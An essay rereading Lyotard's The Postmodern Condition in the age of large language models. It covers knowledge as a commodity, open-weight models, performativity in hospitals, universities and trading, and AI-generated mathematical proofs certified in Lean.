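# Lyotard's The Postmodern Condition Reread in the Era of Machine Learning

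## What did The Postmodern Condition argue, and why is it being read again?

*The Postmodern Condition* is a short book about knowledge in computerised societies by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998), published in Paris in 1979. The president of Quebec's universities council, the Conseil des Universités, had asked him for a report on the state of knowledge in the most highly developed societies. Lyotard, a former Marxist, was then teaching at the University of Paris VIII. Cosma Shalizi (2020), in a review also titled *The Postmodern Condition*, thinks the council made the request because, by the late 1970s, people outside military research and science fiction had begun to sense that connected computers might soon be everywhere. Lyotard warned his readers that he was a philosopher and not an expert, and wrote that an expert knows what he knows and what he does not know,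 while a philosopher does not.

The report made Lyotard world-famous, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jean-François Lyotard (1924—1998)* ranks it among his more minor works. Much of that fame comes from one line in the introduction, which defines the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives". The line makes little sense without the surrounding argument, which starts with machines and markets.

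Lyotard expected that, as computers spread, research and teaching would keep only the knowledge that people could translate into quantities of information. Suppliers and users of knowledge would then relate to it as producers and consumers relate to goods. Suppliers would produce it to sell, users would buy it to produce something else, and neither would treat it as an end in itself any longer. His forecasts about data banks, the computerised information stores of the 1970s, depend on this thesis that knowledge becomes a commodity.

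The change raised a question of authority, which Lyotard calls legitimation. He explains it by analogy with law. A law requires some class of citizens to do something, and legitimation is the process that gives a legislator the right to make that law. Similarly, scientists will consider a statement only if it is consistent and stands up to experiment. Lyotard asks what gave the people who set those conditions the right to do so.

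Lyotard borrows the idea of a language game from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A language game is a kind of talk with its own rules about which utterances count as valid moves, much as chess has rules about how a bishop may move. For example, an army recruit who is told "clean that rifle" can obey, refuse or ask who gave the order, but "that's false" is not a valid reply. Lyotard argues that many such games hold society together, that the players keep the rules in force by agreement, and that no master game sets the rules for all the others.

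Lyotard describes science as a game that ultimately accepts only one kind of move, the statement that is true or false of some object. When Copernicus says that the planets travel in circles, he must be able to prove it and rebut anyone who denies it, and his listeners must in principle be able to do the same. But scientists also need a way to show that a proof is a good one. Lyotard says they rely on two working rules: they may take as real whatever they can produce proof for, and the same object cannot yield contradictory proofs. Experts agree on these rules rather than discovering them by experiment, and they ask newcomers to accept them. Because a request is neither true nor false, scientists cannot certify the rules with the only kind of statement that the rules admit. Plato, as Lyotard reads him, had already faced this problem and switched genres to get around it, defending knowledge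 in the *Republic* with a story about prisoners in a cave.

### Two stories about why knowledge matters

Modern Europe had larger stories about where history was going, and people used them to justify knowledge and institutions together. Lyotard calls these stories grand narratives, or metanarratives, and discusses two at length.

In the story of emancipation, the hero is the people, who have a right to the science that priests and tyrants have kept from them and who win it back through schooling. Lyotard's example is the education policy of the French Third Republic. Science earns its authority by serving people who govern themselves, and scientists may refuse to help a state they judge unjust. In the German story, the hero is a "spirit" that comes to know itself as the sciences develop. Lyotard finds this story in the plans made for the University of Berlin between 1807 and 1810. Wilhelm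 von Humboldt, the Prussian official who settled those plans, wanted research to follow only its own rules and yet to form the nation's moral character. Philosophy was to join the two aims by giving each science its place in a single development, as Hegel later attempted in his *Encyclopedia*. On this view, a science such as chemistry needs no outside purpose to justify it, because its worth lies in its place in the whole.

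Shalizi objects that the two stories fit France and Germany but that Lyotard ignores Britain, "never mind the rest of the world". Lyotard notes that the United States copied the German research university, but he never asks whether Americans also adopted the idealist philosophy behind it. Fredric Jameson, the American critic who wrote the foreword to the 1984 English translation, had already called both stories national myths. According to a review in caa.reviews, John E. Drabinski argues in an essay on Caribbean literature that Lyotard's idea of the postmodern is rooted in a Western narrative that does not apply elsewhere, and the philosopher Yuk Hui makes the same point about China.

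### Disbelief, and what took over

By 1979, Lyotard thought, both stories had lost their credibility. He considers post-war technology and the revival of liberal capitalism as causes, but doubts that they explain enough, because he thinks the stories were flawed from the start. German philosophers demanded that all knowledge justify itself, but their own story fails that test because it assumes a developing spirit, which one has to accept without justification. The story of emancipation fails for a different reason. The

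 statement "The door is closed" doesn't settle whether anyone should open it, and a true description of a society likewise doesn't prove that a policy is just. Lyotard calls the resulting loss of belief "incredulity toward metanarratives". People go on doing science and telling stories, but they no longer accept one large story about history as the justification for everything else.

The point about the door is the old distinction between "is" and "ought". Shalizi, who took the scientists' side in the academic quarrels of the 1990s over postmodernism, readily accepts it and expects that Max Weber, Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper would have too. He reads the disbelief as directed at stories about science, not at the reliability of science. That reading is mostly right, and it makes the argument much less scandalous. But Shalizi takes legitimation to concern only why science is worth pursuing,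 while Lyotard's comparison with the law also covers the conditions under which scientists accept a statement. Shalizi does allow that in places Lyotard seems to mean something stronger, that science undermines itself, but he says this worry was already at least a century old when Lyotard wrote.

It is unclear whether people had really stopped believing in grand narratives. Lyotard asserts that most people no longer even miss the lost narrative, but his evidence comes from artists and philosophers in turn-of-the-century Vienna, who don't represent most people. Jameson suspected that the grand narratives still shape how people think and act without anyone professing them.

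Lyotard argues that spending on research is now justified by performativity, by which he means judging knowledge by how well it improves a system's ratio of output to input. In his account, proof requires instruments that cost money, so the wealthiest researchers have the best chance of being right, and their backers want power or profit in return. Legitimation by performativity is the thesis that knowledge now gets its authority from this test, as it once did from the grand narratives, so that students and governments ask whether knowledge is useful before they ask whether it is true. Shalizi thinks the word has probably misled many readers, because the philosopher J. L. Austin had used "performative" for an utterance that brings about what it states, as when a rector declares a university open, whereas Lyotard is talking about efficiency.

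Shalizi also finds Lyotard inconsistent about where legitimacy comes from. Lyotard says postmodern people all know that it can come only from their own talk and practice, but a few pages later he says technical efficiency has been supplying it since the first industrial revolution. And "science makes technological power possible" sounds much like another story about why science matters. The introduction to The Postmodern Condition strengthens the suspicion, because Lyotard lists the creation of wealth among the grand narratives there, though he never treats it as one again.

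Lyotard rejected efficiency as the final standard. He argued that it cannot determine what is true or just, and that managers who apply it to everything end up threatening to exclude whoever does not fit, which he called terror. He also rejected the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's remedy of open discussion that ends in consensus, because he saw no set of rules that all language games could share. He instead proposed paralogy, a move that changes the rules of a field and is justified by the new ideas it generates. He claimed that science already worked this way, citing as evidence Gödel's theorem in logic, quantum physics and the newer mathematics of fractals and catastrophes.

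Lyotard's knowledge was weakest on the science. According to a Wikipedia passage that John Pistelli (2021) quotes in *Jean-François Lyotard, The Postmodern Condition*, Lyotard later admitted that his knowledge of the science was "less than limited", that he had made stories up, and that he had cited books he had not read. He called the report a parody and the worst of his books. Parts of the report support his admission. To show how quantum theory upsets prediction, for example, he describes measuring the density of air in smaller and smaller spheres until the readings vary wildly. Quantum theory isn't needed to explain this variation, which occurs because air consists of separate particles with gaps between them.

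### What survives if the history is wrong

That confession weakens the claim that modern science vindicates paralogy. Shalizi criticizes the whole report more broadly as ordinary futurology of its decade, a French counterpart to Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980), and thinks John Brunner's science-fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider* was the better forecast. Lyotard was right that computers would matter, but Shalizi, who admits the text is ambiguous, thinks it was wrong about how they would handle knowledge. Like many people at the time, Lyotard seems to have expected that someone would first have to recode knowledge in a form that represented its meaning for the machine. Instead, computers stored text as strings of characters, and search engines worked largely by counting which words occur where and which pages link to which.

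Large language models took this approach much further. Developers train such a model on an enormous collection of text, which nobody has to translate into a formal language first. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions, training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then usually train it further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly, so that it can answer questions and carry out tasks.

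Even if the forecast was partly wrong and the French and German history does not generalise, the gap between describing and prescribing remains, because it is a point of logic. The regress of proof also remains, because researchers in any country have to agree on what will count as a result before they can have one, and no result can settle that for them.

Lyotard's claim about performativity survives in a reduced form. We can still check, country by country, whether funders judge research by its returns, regardless of whether anyone there ever believed in the march of spirit. But his claim that efficiency replaced a lost faith does not hold. English writers had been defending science by its usefulness since Francis Bacon in the early seventeenth century, so in Britain there may never have been such a faith to replace. Lyotard did qualify his scenario, asking readers to give it no predictive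 value, only "strategic value" for the question it raised, though he added almost at once that it stood a good chance of coming true.

### The centenary issue

Philosophers had begun to revise their opinion of the report before the current wave of interest in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) describes it as more prescient than people realised at the time, and *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience* (2022) uses his later writings on technology to examine synthetic biology and data science. The centenary of Lyotard's birth fell in August 2024. *Lyotard and the 21st Century*, a special issue of the philosophy of technology journal Technophany edited by Yuk Hui and Pieter Lemmens, marked it two years late, on 25 August 2026.

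The issue's summary presents Lyotard as more than a "postmodern" thinker. It names five of his concepts as resources for confronting artificial intelligence, ecological crisis and the growing hold of techno-economic systems: the differend, infancy, the inhuman, performativity and technics. Performativity is the one most closely tied to the 1979 report. The differend, a dispute that no rule common to both sides can settle fairly, comes from a 1983 book, which Andreas Broeckmann (2024), in *Lyotard * 100, and the Immatériaux interviews*, recommends as probably the more important of the two to read now. Broeckmann also corrects a misreading of the report that is still common, pointing out that Lyotard diagnosed the end of the grand narratives but did not celebrate it.

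Several contributors to the issue write mainly about other parts of Lyotard's thought. Franziska Aigner writes on Heidegger and the forgetting of technology, and Anna De Martino on maps. Futoshi Hoshino discusses words such as "terror" and "inhuman", which Lyotard used both for what capitalism does to people and for ways of resisting it. *System Failure* (2025), another article in the issue, makes the plainest case for going back to the report itself. It argues that events have confirmed much of what Lyotard wrote there about the growing influence of technology on social and political life. It also finds massive fault-lines in the System, his term for the self-regulating order that performativity serves, and suggests that they might open ways to resist it.

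## Has knowledge become a product that machines store and sell?

Lyotard's predictions about knowledge build on one another. The first, that people would have to translate learning into quantities of information for computers, was wrong. He thought that societies would abandon whatever nobody could translate, and that knowledge stored in machines would become separate from the person who knows it, which he called exteriorisation. The old idea that acquiring knowledge also forms a mind would die out. States would fight over the new commodity as they had fought for territory, and machines would take over part of the teaching. On the last page of The Postmodern Condition, Lyotard also demands that the public have free access to the data banks.

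### The translation that proved unnecessary

The first prediction fits the computers of 1979 well. An airline that wanted to sell seats by computer had to decide beforehand that a booking consists of a name, a flight number and a date, and its clerks had to type each one into the right field. The system had no field for other facts, such as that a passenger was flying to a funeral. Lyotard inferred that computers bring "a certain logic" with them, and with it rules about which statements people will accept as knowledge.

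Developers of large language models did not need to put knowledge into fields, because a model learns from ordinary prose such as repair manuals and arguments on web forums. Software still translates the text in a sense, by cutting it into fragments and giving each one a number, and one could defend Lyotard on that basis. But his prediction requires that some knowledge cannot be translated, and software can number the fragments of any text.

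Some knowledge still gets left behind, but for a different reason. Training takes a great deal of text or recorded speech, and developers find little of either for skills that people teach by showing, or for languages with few writers. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, gives the example of te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has hardly any commercial market. Nothing about the language prevents it from being coded, and a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for it despite the small market. Lyotard's prediction that societies will abandon some knowledge therefore holds up better than his argument for it, because markets cause much of the loss that he attributed to the machine.

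### One question, put to a database and to a model

Suppose someone looks up the capital of Kazakhstan in a database of countries. The program finds the row for Kazakhstan and the column for capitals, and returns whatever an editor typed in that cell, in this case "Astana". It returns the same word every time. If the editor made a mistake, everyone gets the wrong answer until someone corrects that one cell. If the row is missing, the program returns nothing.

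A language model has no such cell. It turns the question into numbers and uses billions of learned parameters (internal numbers adjusted during training) to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It then picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. "Astana" gets the highest probability because of patterns in what people have written about Kazakhstan. The capital was Almaty until 1997, and Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so the training text contains, unsorted, three answers that were each true at some time. A model that has learned which name goes with which date can also give the capital's name in 2020, which a table with a single column for capitals cannot. But nobody can update the model by retyping one cell, and where it has learned too little, it may guess when the database would have returned nothing.

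Search engines are closer than language models to Lyotard's data bank. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that they retrieve and rank existing documents, and leave users to compare several and judge which to believe. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) describes a language model as holding the forms of an immense archive of human writing statistically in its parameters, and says that people must still interpret and verify the output. They have less evidence to work with than search engine users, because a bare answer comes without the documents behind it. Developers have partly fixed this by letting models search the web or query a database before they answer, which makes the data bank one of the model's tools.

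In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) notes that people sometimes assume a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, although nobody fully understands what models learn from their data. Budding proposes looking for tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning a structure inside the model that causes and explains its answers even though it contains no explicit rule.

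Lyotard called data banks "the Encyclopedia of tomorrow" and "nature" for postmodern people, because they hold more than any user can take in. The comparison with nature suits a language model better than a data bank, because researchers have to run experiments to find out what a model has learned, instead of looking it up as an encyclopedia's editors can.

### What is for sale

Companies sell access to models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices as $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model produces, half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. Customers could pay double for a version that was two to three times as fast.

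It is less clear that these customers are buying knowledge. A true answer costs the same as a false one of equal length. In his foreword to Lyotard's *Postmodern Condition*, Fredric Jameson found it difficult to fit information into the Marxist theory of commodities, because nobody knew how to measure mental work or "informational bits" in hours of labour. The token supplies a unit, but it measures computing, and the buyer carries the risk that the answer is worthless. Lyotard also goes too far when he says that knowledge "loses its use-value". The term comes from Marx, who held that nobody can sell a thing that is useless to everyone. Lyotard can fairly claim that companies produce answers to sell them, whatever the buyer wants them for.

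The commodity thesis fits the way developers acquire their text better. Lyotard described buyers who use knowledge to produce something else, which is close to what happens under a training licence. In 2023, the Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI, reselling stories written for readers as material for a model. But developers have also trained models on enormous amounts of web text without paying for it, including Wikipedia, whose volunteers never offered it for sale.

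"Capture" describes this better than "exchange". The word is central to Vanvlasselaer's *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), a French master's thesis on platforms such as YouTube and Uber. Vanvlasselaer argues that platforms capture their users' tastes and even their technical knowledge, and follows the philosopher Bernard Stiegler in warning that people then lose the abilities the machines have absorbed. That would be a harsher exteriorisation than the familiar kind, in which an author who puts knowledge into a book still has it afterwards. But whether people really lose skills this way is a factual question that Stiegler's theory cannot settle.

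States and firms compete over AI much as Lyotard expected them to compete over information, though what they compete for has changed. *Who Knows?*, an essay on Lyotard in the journal Ctrl-Z that covers web search and academic publishing, found his forecast credible after WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden's release of American intelligence documents. Those disputes were over records, which are valuable while the other side lacks them, whereas some AI competitors give their product away. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had public weights, meaning anyone could download their learned parameters. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Lyotard's opening chapter mentions China only as a market that will probably open.

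### Teaching by machine

Lyotard saw no strict need for a lecturer in front of silent students. He wrote that, to the extent that learning can be put into computer language, universities can leave the teaching of established knowledge to machines that connect libraries and data banks to "intelligent terminals" for students. In *Postmodern Paradox*, Dennis (2025) reads this passage as anticipating robots in the classroom, long before AI became a preoccupation in education. Dennis connects it with "teacherbots", programs that supplement or replace a human teacher, and with AI assistants such as Khanmigo that children may grow up with. Dennis's larger worry is servitude. The pedagogues of ancient Greece were typically slaves, and Dennis thinks plans for robot servants revive an old idea that people ought to find troubling.

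The passage deserves less credit as a forecast than Dennis gives it. Students at the University of Illinois were already taking lessons from a computer system called PLATO in the 1960s, and in 1970 the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell described a program that quizzed students on the geography of South America and answered their questions. Lyotard's terminals do less than these systems because they only retrieve information. An AI tutor can work out where a pupil went wrong in long division and set another problem that addresses the mistake.

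Lyotard is more useful on what students would still have to learn. He thought they would need computing as they need a foreign language, and would also need to know which memory bank holds an answer and how to word a question to avoid misunderstanding. Dennis similarly expects teachers to spend less time on content and more on showing students how to use the machines. Computing has turned out to be optional, since students can now type an ordinary question and let the model choose the source, though the wording still matters. Lyotard's list omits checking the answer, and the need to check makes it hard to replace content with technique. A student can't judge whether an AI tutor's explanation is right without some of the knowledge that the tutor was supposed to save them from having to remember.

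Lyotard also claimed that replacing teachers with machines looks intolerable only to people who still believe in grand narratives, such as the emancipation of humanity. That can't be right, because a parent who believes in none of them may still object that a child gives up sooner when there is no adult in the room.

### What free access would mean now

At the end of the book, Lyotard describes two futures for computers. They could become the perfect instrument for controlling a market that includes knowledge, or they could help groups who are arguing about rules by giving them information they usually lack. He says that opening the data banks to everyone would in principle be enough to bring about the second, better future. People who argue would then have what game theorists call perfect information, as in chess, where neither player hides anything. One side's gain would not have to be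 the other's loss, because the supply of possible statements never runs out.

*Who Knows?* calls perfect information a fantasy. Lyotard had criticised the ideology of "communicational transparency", the belief that society advances so long as its messages are rich in information and easy to decode. According to the essay, he slips back into that belief when he assumes that opening the data banks would put all the players in the same position. Researchers now publish far more than anyone can read, links die, and even specialists can't be sure that their point is new. The difficulty now is finding things and being noticed, rather than getting access. The essay also points out that knowledge, in Lyotard's broad sense, includes know-how and the ability to tell a good statement from a bad one. AI helps with finding things, since a model can go through many more papers than a person can, but it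 helps much less when the reader can't judge what it finds.

Opening a language model is also more complicated than opening a data bank, because a developer can release the weights but withhold the training data, and access to computing power is a separate matter. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, it led all open-weight models and was 93 days behind the proprietary ones, measured by when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on an index of tests. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached that score earlier with private models. Jameson had feared a "global private monopoly of information", and a model this strong that anyone may download counts against that fear. But he also doubted that a well-meaning technical elite would ever undo such a monopoly,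 and thought it would take political action. The public has these weights because one company chose to release them, under a licence it wrote itself, and that company can keep its next model private.

Few people can run an open model as large as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, whose page gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 5.6 terabytes, and even compressed to a quarter of that, they are far too big for a home computer's graphics card. Mozilla asked some 1,400 developers about their difficulties with open models, and the most common answer, given by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Most people will have to rent the open model from someone who owns the servers, though they can choose which provider to use.

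Training data are usually the least open part of a model release. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, before K3.1 Pro came out, and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

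In 1979, Lyotard asked who would decide which data were forbidden if a firm such as IBM put data banks into orbit. Moonshot made that decision for K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking material before it released the weights. Leaving a text out of the training data is less certain to work than deleting a record from a data bank, because the model may learn the same thing from other texts. The removal may well have been wise, but nobody can tell from the weights what the company took out.

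Since Lyotard wanted free access so that people could argue about the rules on equal terms, published training data would serve his purpose better than published weights. The Māori broadcaster's case suggests that free access is not the "quite simple" principle he thought it was. The broadcaster works under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them, and a law that opened every data bank to everyone would override it. Lyotard, who wanted no group to impose its rules on another, does not say whether open access or the communities' licence should take precedence.

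## Is performance replacing understanding as the test of knowledge?

People who can't check an answer can still see whether acting on it gets results. Lyotard called this kind of test performativity and thought it was already taking over research and teaching. The philosopher Massimiliano Simons applies the idea to data science in *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience*, after correcting three common misreadings of Lyotard.

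Simons points out that The Postmodern Condition is mainly about what replaces metanarratives, though most readers remember it for its account of their end. This is a fair reading, since Lyotard devotes one chapter to performativity in research and another to performativity in teaching.

Readers also tend to treat performativity as another name for capitalism. Simons argues that Lyotard saw capitalism as the latest form of a drive towards efficiency that is older than humanity. The evidence comes mostly from later books such as *The Inhuman* (1988), where Lyotard describes capital as the effect of a cosmic process in which things become more complex. But in a passage from the 1979 report that Simons quotes, Lyotard says that the desire for wealth, more than the desire for knowledge, first forced technology to improve its performance. Simons's reading therefore fits Lyotard's work as a whole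 better than it fits *The Postmodern Condition*.

Simons also corrects the view that Lyotard dropped the subject after 1979. In the early 1980s Lyotard began using the word "technoscience", probably taken from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, to mean science and technology fused into one enterprise governed by performance. But if the drive behind technoscience is as old as the universe, it can't explain why anything changed in the twentieth century. Simons answers that metanarratives restrained this drive until people stopped believing them. His reading therefore depends on the same history of lost belief that fits France and Germany better than Britain.

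### Trading at the speed of light

Simons looks for two signs that a field has become a technoscience. First, its members judge knowledge mainly by what people can do with it and how much it improves the system they work in. Second, they stop treating the human body as the standard and try whatever works better. By "body" he means ways of thinking and living as well as the physical body.

One of Simons's examples is *The Master Algorithm* (2015), in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos hopes for a single learning program that could derive all knowledge from data. It would discover the laws of physics from experimental results, and a digital model of each person would negotiate with other people's models. Simons objects that Domingos treats human desires as fixed, although companies can use algorithms to change them. The objection is good, but the book is an awkward example of performativity.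 A program that discovered the laws of physics would give people explanations as well as predictions, and Domingos's promise of longer, happier lives sounds like the old story of emancipation.

Simons's main case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities in fractions of a second without a person approving each trade. Firms compete so hard on speed that the speed of light limits them, and the human body is no longer the standard. It is less clear that performativity governs the knowledge involved. A firm that trades a microsecond before its rivals makes money, but if they all pay to become equally fast, none of them gains and the whole market has higher costs. Lyotard's performativity concerns the efficiency of the system, which such a race can lower. Traders also judged information by its returns long before they had computers, so performance has not replaced an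 older test.

Simons also discusses episodes such as the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. He follows the geographer Louise Amoore, who holds that algorithms show their normal rationality when they seem to go mad. Both orderly trading and a crash would then confirm the thesis, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

Simons's other field, synthetic biology, suits the thesis better, because some researchers there changed their goal. Researchers first wanted to know the smallest set of genes an organism needs, as a clue to the simplest early life. Later, some of them set out to build such a cell as a "chassis" to which they could add genes for making medicines or industrial chemicals. Simons published the article in April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so it offers no comparable case for language models.

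*A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* applies Lyotard to AI, but it lists performativity, along with vulnerability and novelty, among the dimensions of his "inhuman" that a broader view of the human should include. Simons distinguishes the inhumanity of the pressure to perform from that of a child's unformed state, which Lyotard wanted to protect because it leaves room for thinking. Simons's reading is closer to the text, since Lyotard warned in *The Inhuman* against confusing the two.

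### The price of an explanation

Scientific and medical prediction is a better place than finance to look for the change Lyotard described. In an invented example, a hospital wants to predict which of 1,000 patients will be readmitted within a month, and can buy one of two programs, each priced at €100,000 a year. The explanatory program uses a few factors that doctors understand and classifies 800 patients correctly. The opaque program combines hundreds of factors in a way nobody can follow and classifies 850 correctly. For every €1,000, the hospital gets 8 correct predictions from the explanatory program and 8.5 from the opaque one. If performativity is the only criterion, the hospital should buy the opaque program.

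The next year, the hospital starts sending nurses to patients' homes, and both programs become less accurate. The doctors notice that living alone no longer raises the risk as much, so they correct the explanatory program, which gets 790 patients right. Nobody knows what to correct in the opaque program, which gets 700 right. Over the two years, the explanatory program gets 1,590 patients right and the opaque program 1,550. Understanding can therefore improve performance when conditions change. If conditions had stayed the same, the opaque program would have gotten 1,700 right and the explanatory program 1,600, and anyone who still preferred the explanation would have needed another argument, for example that patients have a right to know why the hospital considers them a risk. Lyotard feared that institutions would stop listening to such arguments.

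Opaque programs may owe their authority to belief in a hidden order rather than to efficiency. One line of criticism treats data science as an heir to Neoplatonism, an ancient philosophy that influenced Copernicus and Galileo. Neoplatonists held that a perfect order lies behind the imperfect world of the senses and that mathematics helps us reach it. On this view, people trust an algorithm because it seems to reveal that order, and they go on trusting it when the results disappoint. Such a belief would explain why a hospital kept a program that predicted badly, which it would drop if it cared only about performance. So where buyers never measure the results, or ignore them, Neoplatonism explains more than performativity does.

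### Grades and papers

Universities measure their own output as well. As Simons reads Lyotard, they try to produce ever more articles and PhDs without having to ask why anyone needs more, and they judge teaching by the number of degrees or by what graduates earn. In an article from The Conversation, republished by the South African technology site Stuff, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto and the chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario extend this criticism to students' misuse of generative AI. They argue that North American universities often work as a "knowledge factory", and that students who think the goal is to pass are acting rationally when they misuse AI.

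The article borrows Lyotard's distinction between a "professional intelligentsia", who fill existing jobs, and a "technical intelligentsia", who learn new techniques. Lyotard described most other students as unemployed people who were left out of the statistics. Universities now respond to AI by training both groups. They make sure that graduates really have their professional skills, and they teach "AI literacy". The article instead favors replacing grades with feedback and building courses around dialogue.

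The article explains the students' motive well, but the problem is less efficiency itself than universities rewarding a grade after it has stopped measuring the skill. A university that took performativity seriously would want to stop the cheating, because employers lose output when graduates can't do the jobs they trained for. The article also gives no evidence that students misuse AI less in courses without grades.

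Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026) defend Humboldt's university in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, though they do not cite Lyotard, who thought nobody believed its founding story any more. They argue that academics and students who rely on language models turn from producers of knowledge into "epistemic consumers", while technology companies gain more say over what counts as knowledge. Their evidence includes a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which greater confidence in AI went with less critical thinking, though a survey can't establish which caused which. They also admit that universities rarely lived up to Humboldt's ideal, but they still want to aim at it. This position is more useful against Lyotard than the survey, because people can want universities to teach citizens to reason together without believing that history is heading that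 way.

AI is also making paper counts, one of the universities' favourite measures, less reliable. Many departments count papers when they hire, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects AI to lead to more of them. His *How Will We Judge?* (2026) cautiously endorses guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Under these, a department would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and would examine more closely than before how well the candidate understands them, perhaps in a talk at the blackboard. Understanding would then count for more in hiring because papers had become so easy to produce, the reverse of what Lyotard expected. Departments might still value understanding only as a sign of future output, however.

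### Does the richest researcher win?

Lyotard thought the cost of scientific instruments had created an "equation between wealth, efficiency, and truth". AI-written mathematics provides a test of this idea. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day.

The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The permanent is harder to compute for large tables, although it looks simpler without the minus sign. As Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the table's size, while Anthropic's proof shows that for the permanent it grows faster than any fixed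 power.

Both proofs have versions in Lean, a free program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how powerful their computer was.

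Lyotard's equation combines the cost of finding a result with the cost of getting others to accept it. In experimental physics the two are hard to separate, because repeating an experiment may require another expensive instrument. In mathematics, however, a company can now spend a lot of money finding a proof that others can check cheaply.

Money still affects which truths anyone finds. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not released. According to Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Fortnow also wonders whether departments will end up rewarding candidates for access to expensive models. But models on public sale also help. Aaronson describes a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, on a question that had been open for decades.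 Its three academic authors credit the main ideas to one of these public models, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Checking a proof in Lean also depends on human judgement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean's language incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem. Much as Lyotard said scientists have to agree on the rules of proof, mathematicians have to agree that the formal statement means what they intended, and wealth gives nobody a special advantage in that discussion.

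### Certified before anyone understands it

Angjelin Hila, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, sees AI proofs certified by Lean as the sharpest case of knowledge that is reliably true but that people no longer need to understand to use. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), a post for Springer Nature's Research Communities, Hila warns of "radical epistemic externalism". Externalists hold that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even when the believer can't give the reasons for it. Most patients know in this way that their medicine works, but they assume that a pharmacologist somewhere could explain it, whereas there may at first be no expert who can explain a certified AI proof.

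In October, the day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settled the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately best solutions to many problems. It had a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) reports that other people worried that OpenAI's proofs gave no insight.

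Mathematicians could check proofs they didn't understand long before AI. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had nothing to say. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

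Researchers are doing similar work on AI's results. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and a branch of theory rested on the assumption that no method could do much better. Anthropic's Claude found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

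For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work in each step. The discovery is close to worthless as a way of getting more output from less input. Researchers cared about it because it refuted an assumption they had relied on for decades, and they wanted to know why it worked even though Lean could certify it without them. This is good evidence that performance has not replaced understanding in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about fields where funders expect a product, and Anthropic presumably had its own reasons for paying.

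### New moves and new rules

Whether such results count as paralogy depends on whether they change the rules of mathematics. Lyotard contrasted paralogy with innovation, which the system uses to become more efficient.

The proofs themselves, however surprising, are moves within the rules, because Lean would reject a proof that broke them. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had started a research programme that used algebraic geometry to attack the question of permanents and determinants. Anthropic's proof uses almost none of that work, but it relies partly on diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to construct a number that differs from every number in a given list. The 3SUM method adapts an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with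 other algebraic identities and failed.

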